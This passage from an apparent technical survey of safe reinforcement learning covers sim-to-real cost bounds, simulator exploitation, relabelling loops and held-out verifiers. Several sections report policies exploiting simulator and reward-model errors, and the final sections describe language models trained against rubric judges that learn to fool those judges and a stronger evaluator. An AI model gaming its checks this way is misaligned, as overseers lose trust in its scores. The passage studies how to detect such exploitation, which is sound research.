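With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the cost can change by up to 9.9. The speed-limit budget of 25 violations in 1,000 steps was about 2.5 after discounting, so this error could take a policy to almost five times its limit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the result to Kearns and Singh (2002) and notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ to 0.995 doubles the horizon and increases the bound to 39.8.

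The best policy usually uses its whole cost budget, so any increase in cost breaks the limit. A margin of 9.9 would prevent this, but the budget is only 2.5.

For small errors, the bound is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose a simulated robot stays in a harmless state forever, while the real one has a 0.1% chance per step of getting stuck in a state where every later step costs 1. The total cost is 0 in simulation and 9.0 in reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves that no error of this size can change the total cost by more. For larger errors, the older bound is too loose to be informative. At ε = 0.1 it allows a change of 990, although the total cost can never exceed 100 and the largest possible change is 90.8.

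Most real errors do far less harm, because the robot recovers. If a slip adds at most 2 to the future cost, the same argument with ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.2. The simulator may also be accurate in the states the policy visits. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version of the bound that averages the transition error over the states the policy visits in simulation. However, training can increase this average if the policy earns more reward by visiting states where the simulator is wrong.

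### Policies that rely on a simulator error

Suppose the simulated tyres never slip. The delivery robot can take a corner slowly for 6 points or at full speed for 8, both at a simulated cost of 0. Training will favour full speed, whatever the budget or the value of λ. If the real robot slides into the shelving at an average cost of 3, the policy met its constraint in simulation only because the simulator left out slipping.

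*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) documents simulator exploitation in a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. Yu, Huey and colleagues started with policies that had learned eight tasks from human demonstrations, then trained them further in simulation with unconstrained reinforcement learning. Average success reached 61.8% in simulation but only 17.8% on the real robot.

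| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a ball into a goal | 91.1% | 20.0% | Struck the table hard and trapped the ball |
| Screw in a light bulb | 99.8% | 37.5% | Pulled the lamp's stand off the table |
| Pick up a credit card | 68.1% | 0% | Swiped the card off its shelf |

The original policies succeeded in 37.8% of attempts on the real robot but only 1.8% in the simulator, which varied the physics and starting positions more widely. Policies did worse on the robot than in the simulator only after training in the simulator. This is good evidence that they learned to exploit the simulator's errors, rather than that the simulator was too easy.

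The tasks had no cost limit for the policy to violate, so this is reward hacking with dangerous side effects. A limit on contact force might not have prevented it, because the policy exploited how the simulator modelled contact.

### Robust constraints and randomized simulators

A robust CMDP replaces the single simulator with a set U of possible environments and requires the policy to stay within budget in all of them:

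maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π, p) ≤ d for every p in U.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this approach in deep reinforcement learning to two 2020 papers, one by Russel and colleagues and one by Mankowitz and colleagues. Later work added proofs of convergence and safety. These problems are hard to solve because the environment worst for cost may differ from the one worst for reward. The methods also usually require large changes to existing training software.

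Engineers therefore tend to use domain randomization, which trains the policy in many simulators with randomly varied properties such as friction and mass. The constraint then usually limits the average cost over the simulators. Unlike a robust constraint, this allows low costs in some simulators to offset high costs in others, as happens with prompts in Safe RLHF.

Neither approach helps if all the simulators share an error. In an example from As and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 on every later step, or to a state that gives neither. Every simulator puts the chance of reaching the costly state at 51% for action A and 50% for action B, but the real chances are 52% and 51%. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 50.49, action A uses the whole budget in simulation and earns more reward, so training chooses it.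 Its real cost is 51.48, which is over the budget, while action B would have stayed within it.

### Penalizing disagreement among simulators

SPiDR, the algorithm of As and colleagues, adds caution where the outcome is sensitive to the simulator's settings. At each step, several simulators with different settings predict the next state, and training uses the cost

c(s, a) + w·v(s, a),

where v is the variance of the predictions, summed over the coordinates of the state, and w is a fixed weight. For example, if three simulators put a car at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 m and agree about everything else, v is 0.027. With w = 45, the penalty is 1.2.

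The proof of safety requires the penalty to be at least as large as the most that simulator error could add to future cost in that state. That amount depends on how far the real next state is likely to be from the simulated one and how quickly future cost changes with distance. Nobody knows these quantities without real data, so the penalty uses the variance as a substitute. This guarantees safety only if the real dynamics are close enough to those of the simulators and w is large enough.

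The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target. It incurred a cost for leaving the arena and a cost for hitting obstacles that was proportional to its kinetic energy. The Go1 had to follow speed commands and incurred a cost of 1 on every step in which any joint exceeded 75% of its limit. The researchers trained each policy only in simulation, then ran five trials on the real car or ten on the real Go1.

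SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots. Policies from plain domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the robots. The paper by As and colleagues plots the measured costs but does not state their values. SPiDR's caution did not reduce performance much. The Go1 walked about as well with either method, and the car did better with SPiDR because SPiDR's slower policies did not overshoot the target. With RAMU, an earlier robust method, the Go1 completed only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but RAMU's policies had been trained without domain randomization.

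Two simpler remedies failed on the car task. In simulation, widening the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe. Cutting the cost budget to zero during training did not make it safe on the real car either, because the algorithm could not find a policy that met that budget. A tighter budget also imposes the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR is most cautious where the simulators disagree.

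These results don't establish that domain randomization exploited a particular simulator error. But in six further tests, which used a second simulator in place of the real world, training with domain randomization underestimated the cost of its policies by more than training with SPiDR did. The size of the error therefore depended on the policy selected in training, as one would expect if training exploited such errors.

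Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error that they all share, as the slippery-car test showed for learned models. Yet in one of the six tests, SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit, even though the training simulators left out tyre forces. The simulators' predictions probably differed most for fast driving, which is also when tyre forces matter most.

As and colleagues recommend starting with a large w on the real system and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the initial w was large enough, and the final policy again has little margin if the environment changes further.

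### Testing each policy before deployment

Tangri and Calliess ask whether a company can keep replacing a working policy with new ones from an inaccurate simulator and, with high probability, never deploy an unsafe one. Their method, Dejavu, tests each candidate on recorded runs of the policy already in use, so no candidate acts in the real world until it has passed.

The test reweights the recorded costs. If the current policy brakes with probability 0.5 in some state and the candidate would brake with probability 0.6, a recorded decision to brake there gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The weight of a later cost is the product of these ratios for all the actions up to that point. The average weighted cost estimates the cost the candidate would have incurred in the same environment. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on this average and deploys the candidate if the bound, plus an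 allowance for costs after the recording ends, is within the limit. The bound stays valid no matter how often engineers check it as data arrive.

Because the risk of passing an unsafe policy adds up over repeated tests, Dejavu divides a total error probability α among them. In the simplest version, the first test gets α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12 and so on, for a total of α over an endless sequence. Dejavu also reuses a successful test's share of α for later tests. If α₀ is the chance that the initial policy was unsafe, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most α + α₀, or 10% in the experiments.

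The simulator's accuracy affects only how much data the tests need, but the guarantee has other conditions. Costs must have a known maximum, and recorded runs must be independent, with the same distribution of starting states and unchanging dynamics. The candidate must not learn from the recordings used to test it. The weights must also stay below a known cap, which is a strong requirement for long runs because a ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 steps multiplies to 131. Cutting off larger weights at the cap lowers the estimated cost, so a candidate that often takes actions the current policy rarely takes could look safer than it is.

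A candidate whose true cost is right at the limit is unlikely to pass the test, because passing requires a gap between the two. When random variation is the main obstacle, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of recorded runs required. Designers therefore have to leave a safety margin in simulation.

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on a speed-limit task, a navigation task and a small grid world, with 20 training runs each. The "real" environments were also simulations, paired with deliberately optimistic training simulators. Dejavu met its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method with a similar safety test was safe but hardly improved on its initial policy. SPiDR was also safe but needed a separately tuned penalty for each environment. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in the real environment,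 earned the most reward but often deployed policies that violated the constraint.

Another guarantee from November 2026, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), covers updates during training. With high probability, any excess over the limit stays below the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus an error that shrinks with more runs. The chance that this bound fails adds up over updates, so 1,000 updates with a 0.01% chance each give a total of up to 10%. The constraint can limit the probability of a collision during a run as well as the average cost. The researchers used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, and they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies only to the environment that supplies the training runs, so by itself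 it does not limit the cost on the real robots.

### Restricting a policy to actions it already knows

Yu and colleagues propose SCORE, a different safeguard against simulator errors. It uses the simulator to choose among actions that a policy learned from real demonstrations. The original policy is a neural network that turns random noise into an action. SCORE freezes this network and trains a second one to select the noise, so reinforcement learning can change how often the robot takes an action but can't produce a very different one. The full version also allows a small correction to the chosen action.

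This is a constraint on the policy's support, the set of actions it can take. Many earlier methods instead penalize changes in the action probabilities. If the original policy uses a quick, reliable grasp 5% of the time, such a penalty discourages using it every time, but a support constraint does not. Yu and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on one task. A weak penalty led to a dangerous strategy, and a strong one preserved the original policy's mistakes. The best compromise succeeded 60% of the time on the robot, compared with 100% for SCORE.

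Across the eight tasks, SCORE raised average success on the robot from 37.8% to 89.9%. The version without corrections reached 79.2%. The best other method reached 59.5%, and it could only make small corrections to the original actions. Each task had 8 to 24 real trials, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single tasks.

Success depended on the variety of the demonstrations. Adding examples of retries after failed grasps did not improve the original policy at picking up a cube, but it raised SCORE's success rate from 40% to 100%. SCORE could not teach a policy trained to grasp cups to pinch a carrot, because that policy had never learned to pinch.

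Staying within the support does not guarantee safety. The demonstrations may include harmful actions, and the frozen network may produce one when given unusual noise. If the simulator rewards such an action, SCORE can make a rare mistake common, much as best-of-N sampling does with a missed violation. Yu and colleagues measured success and described unsafe behaviour, but did not measure a safety cost. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the simulator correctly ranks policies that do only what is possible in the real world.

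### Disturbed observations

A policy can also break its constraint when the physics is unchanged but its observations are wrong. If a disturbance depends only on the current state and changes the action probabilities by at most ε in total variation, the cost changes by at most c_max·ε/(1 − γ)². With the earlier numbers, the bound is 10, slightly more than for a transition error, because a different action can also change the immediate cost.

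An agent can exploit the absence of noise in a simulator. Suppose a robot with perfect simulated sensors learns to pass shelves with 5 cm to spare, because a wider path takes longer and earns less reward. If the real clearance varies around 5 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the robot hits a shelf on 4.8% of passes. With 10 cm to spare, it would do so on 0.04%. The narrow path met the constraint in training only because the simulated sensors were perfect. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would reveal the collisions during training.

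Even harmless visual changes can disrupt a policy. When Yu and colleagues put extra cubes on the table in the bottle-grasping task, both the original policy and the one improved with SCORE failed. Training with the cubes in simulation raised success to 56%, but only in one part of the workspace. When As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a simulated pole-balancing task, the policy saw only small greyscale images and stayed within its limit after the physics changed. They did not disturb the images, so the test provides little evidence about faulty cameras.

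### Environments outside the assumed set

A robust constraint guarantees nothing directly about an environment outside the set U. If the real environment is within ε of some member of U, the transition-error bound still limits the cost to

d + γ·c_max·ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a safety margin of 1 is guaranteed to cover only errors up to about 0.0001. A larger set covers more possible environments but leaves fewer acceptable policies, and it helps only if it varies the property that changes. For example, varying the throttle settings in the race-car simulator, however widely, would not add the missing tyre forces.

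Data from the real environment can reduce the caution needed to stay safe across a large set of possible environments. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) first finds one policy that is safe in every training environment, with some margin. In the real environment, the agent starts with this policy and gradually mixes in others that earn more reward, as it learns from observations how much it can safely add. With high probability, every policy it runs is safe. In a grid world, this method learned faster than the alternatives without violating the constraint.

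The guarantee assumes that the real environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments, and that a single policy can be safe in all of them. If the real environment is too different, the initial policy may already be unsafe, and the agent will run it before collecting any real data that could reveal the problem.

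## Retraining cost models on the states a policy visits

A cost model is least reliable in situations its data doesn't cover, and training can lead a policy into those situations. One remedy is to observe what the trained policy does there, label that behavior and retrain the cost model on it. The policy then changes in response to the new cost model, so designers usually have to repeat the process.

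### The relabelling loop

The basic loop has five steps:

1. Train the policy to maximize reward while its estimated cost, Ĵ(π), stays within the budget.
2. Run the trained policy and record what it does.
3. Label the recordings, using people or a trusted measurement.
4. Add the labels to the earlier data and retrain the cost model.
5. Stop if the labels show that the policy's true cost is within budget. Otherwise return to step 1.

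The three rounds of Safe RLHF roughly followed this pattern.

Suppose the delivery robot can take four routes and the budget is 0, so it may use only routes with a learned cost of 0. At first, the cost model gives all four a cost of 0.

| Route | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorries | 10 | 5 |
| Under the conveyor | 9 | 4 |
| Past the bins | 8 | 3 |
| By the fence | 6 | 0 |

In round 1, the robot goes behind the lorries because that route earns the most. The labels show that the route has a cost of 5, and the retrained model rules it out. The robot goes under the conveyor in round 2. In round 3 it goes past the bins, the only route whose cost the model still gets wrong. In round 4 it takes the fence route, the labels confirm a cost of 0, and the loop ends.

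The loop corrects missed violations because optimization leads the policy to them, but it does not correct false alarms. If the model had wrongly given a cost to a fifth, harmless route worth 7 points, the robot would never have taken it, and no label would have revealed the mistake.

### When the loop ends

If there are K unsafe routes and at least one safe one, every label is correct, and retraining never undoes an earlier correction, the loop ends within K + 1 rounds. The final cost model may still contain errors, but they do no harm while the policy stays the same, because the labels measure that policy's cost directly. With a limited number of test runs, an unsafe policy can pass by luck, and each extra round adds another chance of this happening.

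A real robot has far more than four options. Suppose a harmful strip of floor is 2 m wide and each label corrects the cost model only within 1 cm of the robot's path. Correcting the model across the whole strip could then take 100 rounds. If the harm also depended on speed, load and time of day, with 100 distinguishable values each, there could be 100 million cases to correct. Repeated retraining is practical only if the cost model generalizes well from each label.

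The loop may also never end if old errors return. If the engineers in the example retrained only on the newest labels, the cost model's predictions about the lorries could become wrong again as it learned about the conveyor, and the robot could alternate between the two routes forever. MICE could lose earlier warnings in a similar way because its memory holds only the unsafe states from the previous round.

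Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the same loop with reward models. They trained a small language model for four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the true score became negative once the policy moved far enough from the original model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. However, the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

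Retraining on the data from all rounds worked best. This could be because the older data kept the reward model from repeating earlier errors, or because there was more data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, mixing all the rounds was only slightly better than using the newest round alone, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more.

They also found that a policy that had exploited its reward model was hard to repair. Policies restarted from the original model each round improved steadily, while those continued from the previous round's policy did not recover after the second round. Restarting discards any useful behaviour the policy has learned, but it also removes bad behaviour that further training with a corrected reward model may not remove.

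### Labelling hypothetical behaviour

In the yard example, the robot causes 12 units of harm before the loop ends. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed labelling imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate four kinds of hypothetical run:

- runs on which several reward models disagree
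- runs with the highest predicted reward
- runs with the lowest predicted reward
- runs unlike any that already have labels

A user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models retrain, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied.

The runs with the highest predicted reward show what an optimizer would exploit, before any agent does so in the real environment. The basic loop doesn't correct false alarms, but the runs with the lowest predicted reward can reveal them.

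In a navigation test by Reddy and colleagues, the agent trained near its goal and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. With ReQueST, the reward model identified 100% of unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two methods that collected labels only from real runs in the training environment identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also made it rare for the reward model to classify neutral or unsafe states as good.

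The test strongly favoured hypothetical behaviour, because agents in the training environment seldom came near the trap. Labelling random hypothetical positions also worked but needed more labels, so the four kinds of query account for only part of the advantage. The users were simulated and always gave correct labels.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. Labelling took only 10 hours, with a first round of 500 clips of random behaviour and a second of 200 clips with especially high or low predicted reward.

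The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across arena sizes, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training. All of these falls happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. Removing the runs with falls and repeating the procedure did not significantly change the final agent's safety, so the model did not need examples of falls.

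Both studies treated unsafe behaviour as low reward and set no cost budget, so their results do not show how well a cost model retrained on relabelled data enforces a limit. The results do support looking for errors before deployment.

### Learning costs from labelled segments

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, apply the loop to a budgeted cost. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator watches selected runs, divided into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every step then inherits its segment's label. Let G be how often a state and action appear in safe segments, and B how often they appear in unsafe ones. The estimated probability that they are safe is

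p = G/(G + B),

and the learned cost is 1 if p is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

With correct labels, an unsafe action never appears in a safe segment. Its G is 0, so its learned cost is always 1. A safe action may get a false alarm. For example, if a harmless corridor appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones, p is 0.375 and the learned cost is 1. Since all the errors are false alarms, the learned cost of a policy is never below its true cost:

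J*(π) ≤ Ĵ(π).

Any policy within budget under the learned cost is therefore truly safe, which rules out cost exploitation.

This guarantee requires correct labels and a classifier that reproduces the formula exactly. It also requires labelled examples of every state and action, since p is undefined where G and B are both 0. Unlabelled cases matter most because a neural network still produces an estimate for them, and a policy could exploit an estimate that is too low.

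RLSF is designed to close this gap by showing the evaluator any run that contains enough unlabelled states. The number of requests falls as the policy finds fewer new states. In a comparison of sampling methods, this rule used about 1,950 runs and did better than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000. However, the rule groups similar states and ignores actions, because including actions made performance worse. A new, dangerous action in a familiar state may therefore go unlabelled.

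Shorter segments produce fewer false alarms but need more labels. On the tasks with small obstacles, Chirra and colleagues labelled every step. With a cost limit of 40, a simple robot that had to reach goals incurred a true cost of 35.1 and earned 24.7 points, while the best run trained on the true cost earned 26.2. A simulated car slightly exceeded the limit, at 41.3. The best run trained on the true cost also exceeded it, at 41.7, so the learned cost may not have been responsible. A script generated all the labels from the true cost, so the results don't show how human labelling mistakes would affect the method.

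In an experiment similar to FAITH's frozen-filter test, they froze the cost model learned with the simple robot and trained a four-legged robot against it. The four-legged robot's true cost on the goal task was 37.3, within the limit of 40. This is mildly encouraging, but the robot earned only 1.2 points, so it may have been too poor at the task to find the cost model's errors.

### Searching for states that break a barrier

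A program can label states for a barrier function if engineers specify which states are unsafe and a model predicts the next state. The program checks whether a state inside the supposedly safe region leads out of it. Adversarial training alternates between searching for such counterexamples and retraining the barrier on them.

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, used this approach in an algorithm called CRABS. It starts with a safe policy that earns little reward. An ensemble of learned models predicts several possible next states s′ for each state s, and the search looks for

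the largest −h(s′) among all s with h(s) ≥ 0.

If this number is positive, the policy could leave the region, so training adjusts h to prevent this. The search keeps many candidate states at once so that they do not all converge on the same failure. CRABS then improves the policy within the region, collects more data there and refines its models, which lets the region grow.

On four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with states of two to four dimensions, CRABS had no safety violations in any training run. The other methods had many violations, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum. Those methods learn what is unsafe from violations, whereas CRABS starts with a definition of the unsafe states and only has to learn which actions lead to them. It earned less reward than an unconstrained algorithm on both cart-pole tasks.

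Retraining adds a penalty when h falls below its previous value, to keep the region from shrinking. This could also make a wrongly accepted state harder to remove. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, because the search can miss counterexamples and the true next state may lie outside the ensemble's predictions. They leave larger systems as an open problem, mainly because accurate models of them need much more data.

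Later methods differ mainly in how they search and when they stop. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds each counterexample to the training data until a verifier accepts the barrier or time runs out. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) reuses old counterexamples and stops when the verified region no longer grows. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole regions at once, and a total loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid.

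A search that follows gradients from a few starting points can miss failures elsewhere. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) instead uses decision trees to map the regions where a learned safety function fails, then draws counterexamples from all of them. When the search finds no more, a formal verifier either certifies the function or returns another counterexample. The table shows how much of the truly safe region each method certified and the average time it took.

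| System (dimensions) | Certified, gradient search | Certified, region search | Time, gradient search | Time, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Model car (4) | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Cart-pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

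These are averages of only three runs, and the times for gradient search varied widely. Still, the choice of counterexamples clearly mattered. On the robot arm, training on randomly chosen failures never produced a certificate within 5,000 iterations, while region search produced one in about 2,100.

Clement and colleagues then used the model car's certificate as a safety filter in a more realistic simulator. The ordinary controller crashed in all five runs without the filter and in none with it. The backup controller crashed in four runs when it drove alone, even though the certificate is a proof about that controller. The simulator must have included conditions outside the proof, such as steering delays and changing corridor widths. The filter also braked when the car was about to leave the certified region, and the proof does not cover this braking. The five safe runs are evidence for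 the whole system, but they do not confirm the certificate on its own.

### Invisible harms, rare violations and dangerous data

If labellers can't see a harm, the retraining loop can end with an unsafe policy that is wrongly labelled safe. Better instruments help with known harms, as the thermal sensor did in the hot-plate experiments. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which a future AI system tampers with its surroundings in ways people cannot recognize. They suggest scalable oversight, which is not a ready solution but a research field that develops ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check unaided. Adversarial training has a similar weakness, because it takes the engineers' definition of unsafe states as given.

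Finding rare violations in random runs takes many labels. If one run in 10,000 contains a certain violation, people must label about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even ordinary events can be scarce in random data. In the apple task, only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple.

This problem is less serious for cost exploitation than for accidents in general, because a policy that has learned to exploit an error in the cost model will do so often. If it does so on half its runs, five labelled runs have a 97% chance of including at least one violation. Relabelling therefore requires few runs to find violations that training has reinforced, but many to find rare ones that happen by chance.

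Collecting real violations may be dangerous. ReQueST avoids this by labelling imagined violations, and CRABS by exploring only where its barrier predicts safety. Both depend on a model of the environment learned from data that someone has to collect. The original version of ReQueST collected it by random exploration, which can be unsafe, although several tasks can share the resulting model. The later version used human explorers, who still had accidents.

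In some tasks, failures also come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there are few "nearly unsafe" states to learn from. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes.

### Testing with evaluators the policy never trained against

After several rounds of retraining, a cost model may agree well with its labels and still have errors that the next policy will exploit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers, meaning anything that scores a robot's behaviour, and proposes a test for such exploitation. At each stage of training, developers rescore the runs that the training verifier passed, using a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. The share that the panel rejects indicates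 how much the policy is exploiting the training verifier.

They also propose comparing the improvement according to the panel with the improvement according to the training verifier, from the first stage to the last:

Δ_panel/Δ_proxy.

The ratio is 1 if the panel confirms the whole improvement and 0 if it confirms none. For example, if cost falls from 30 to 9 according to the training cost model, but from 30 to 24 according to the panel, the ratio is 6/21, or 0.29.

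For a constraint, developers should compare the panel's final cost with the budget as well as checking the ratio. If the panel's cost had fallen from 32 to 13, the ratio would be 0.90, but the policy would still be unsafe with a budget of 10.

Wan and colleagues also recommend measuring the verifier's error rate on runs from both the first and the last policy, using the same labelling procedure for each, and counting the bad runs that a deliberate search can get past the verifier. They note that roboticists have not yet run such a search against a learned verifier. They also warn that a one-time correction stops holding after further training, because the policy then produces different runs from those used to calibrate the correction.

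In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. One verifier gave rewards by checking each answer against a list of criteria, and a held-out panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the same criteria independently. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly accepted and calculated what share all three judges rejected.

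With GPT-4o mini as the training verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. These figures are probably underestimates, because all three judges had to reject a criterion. They concern rewards, but a cost model that wrongly accepts unsafe behaviour could fail in the same way.

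A panel that checks the same criteria cannot detect a harm that the criteria omit. Even with the stronger verifier, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges rating the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Some evaluators should therefore judge the behaviour without using the cost function's definition of harm.

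Held-out evaluators can also miss the same errors as the training verifier, as the safety classifiers tested alongside Jev did. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, describes a study in which policies trained against reasoning-model judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used for evaluation. Their answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Agreement between the two judges would have made this look like real improvement, so developers still need people to check some of the answers.

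Running the test throughout training can show when exploitation begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracking the share of criteria that only the training judge counts as met. If developers then retrain the cost model on the stronger judge's verdicts, that judge is no longer independent of training, and they need a new judge for the next round.
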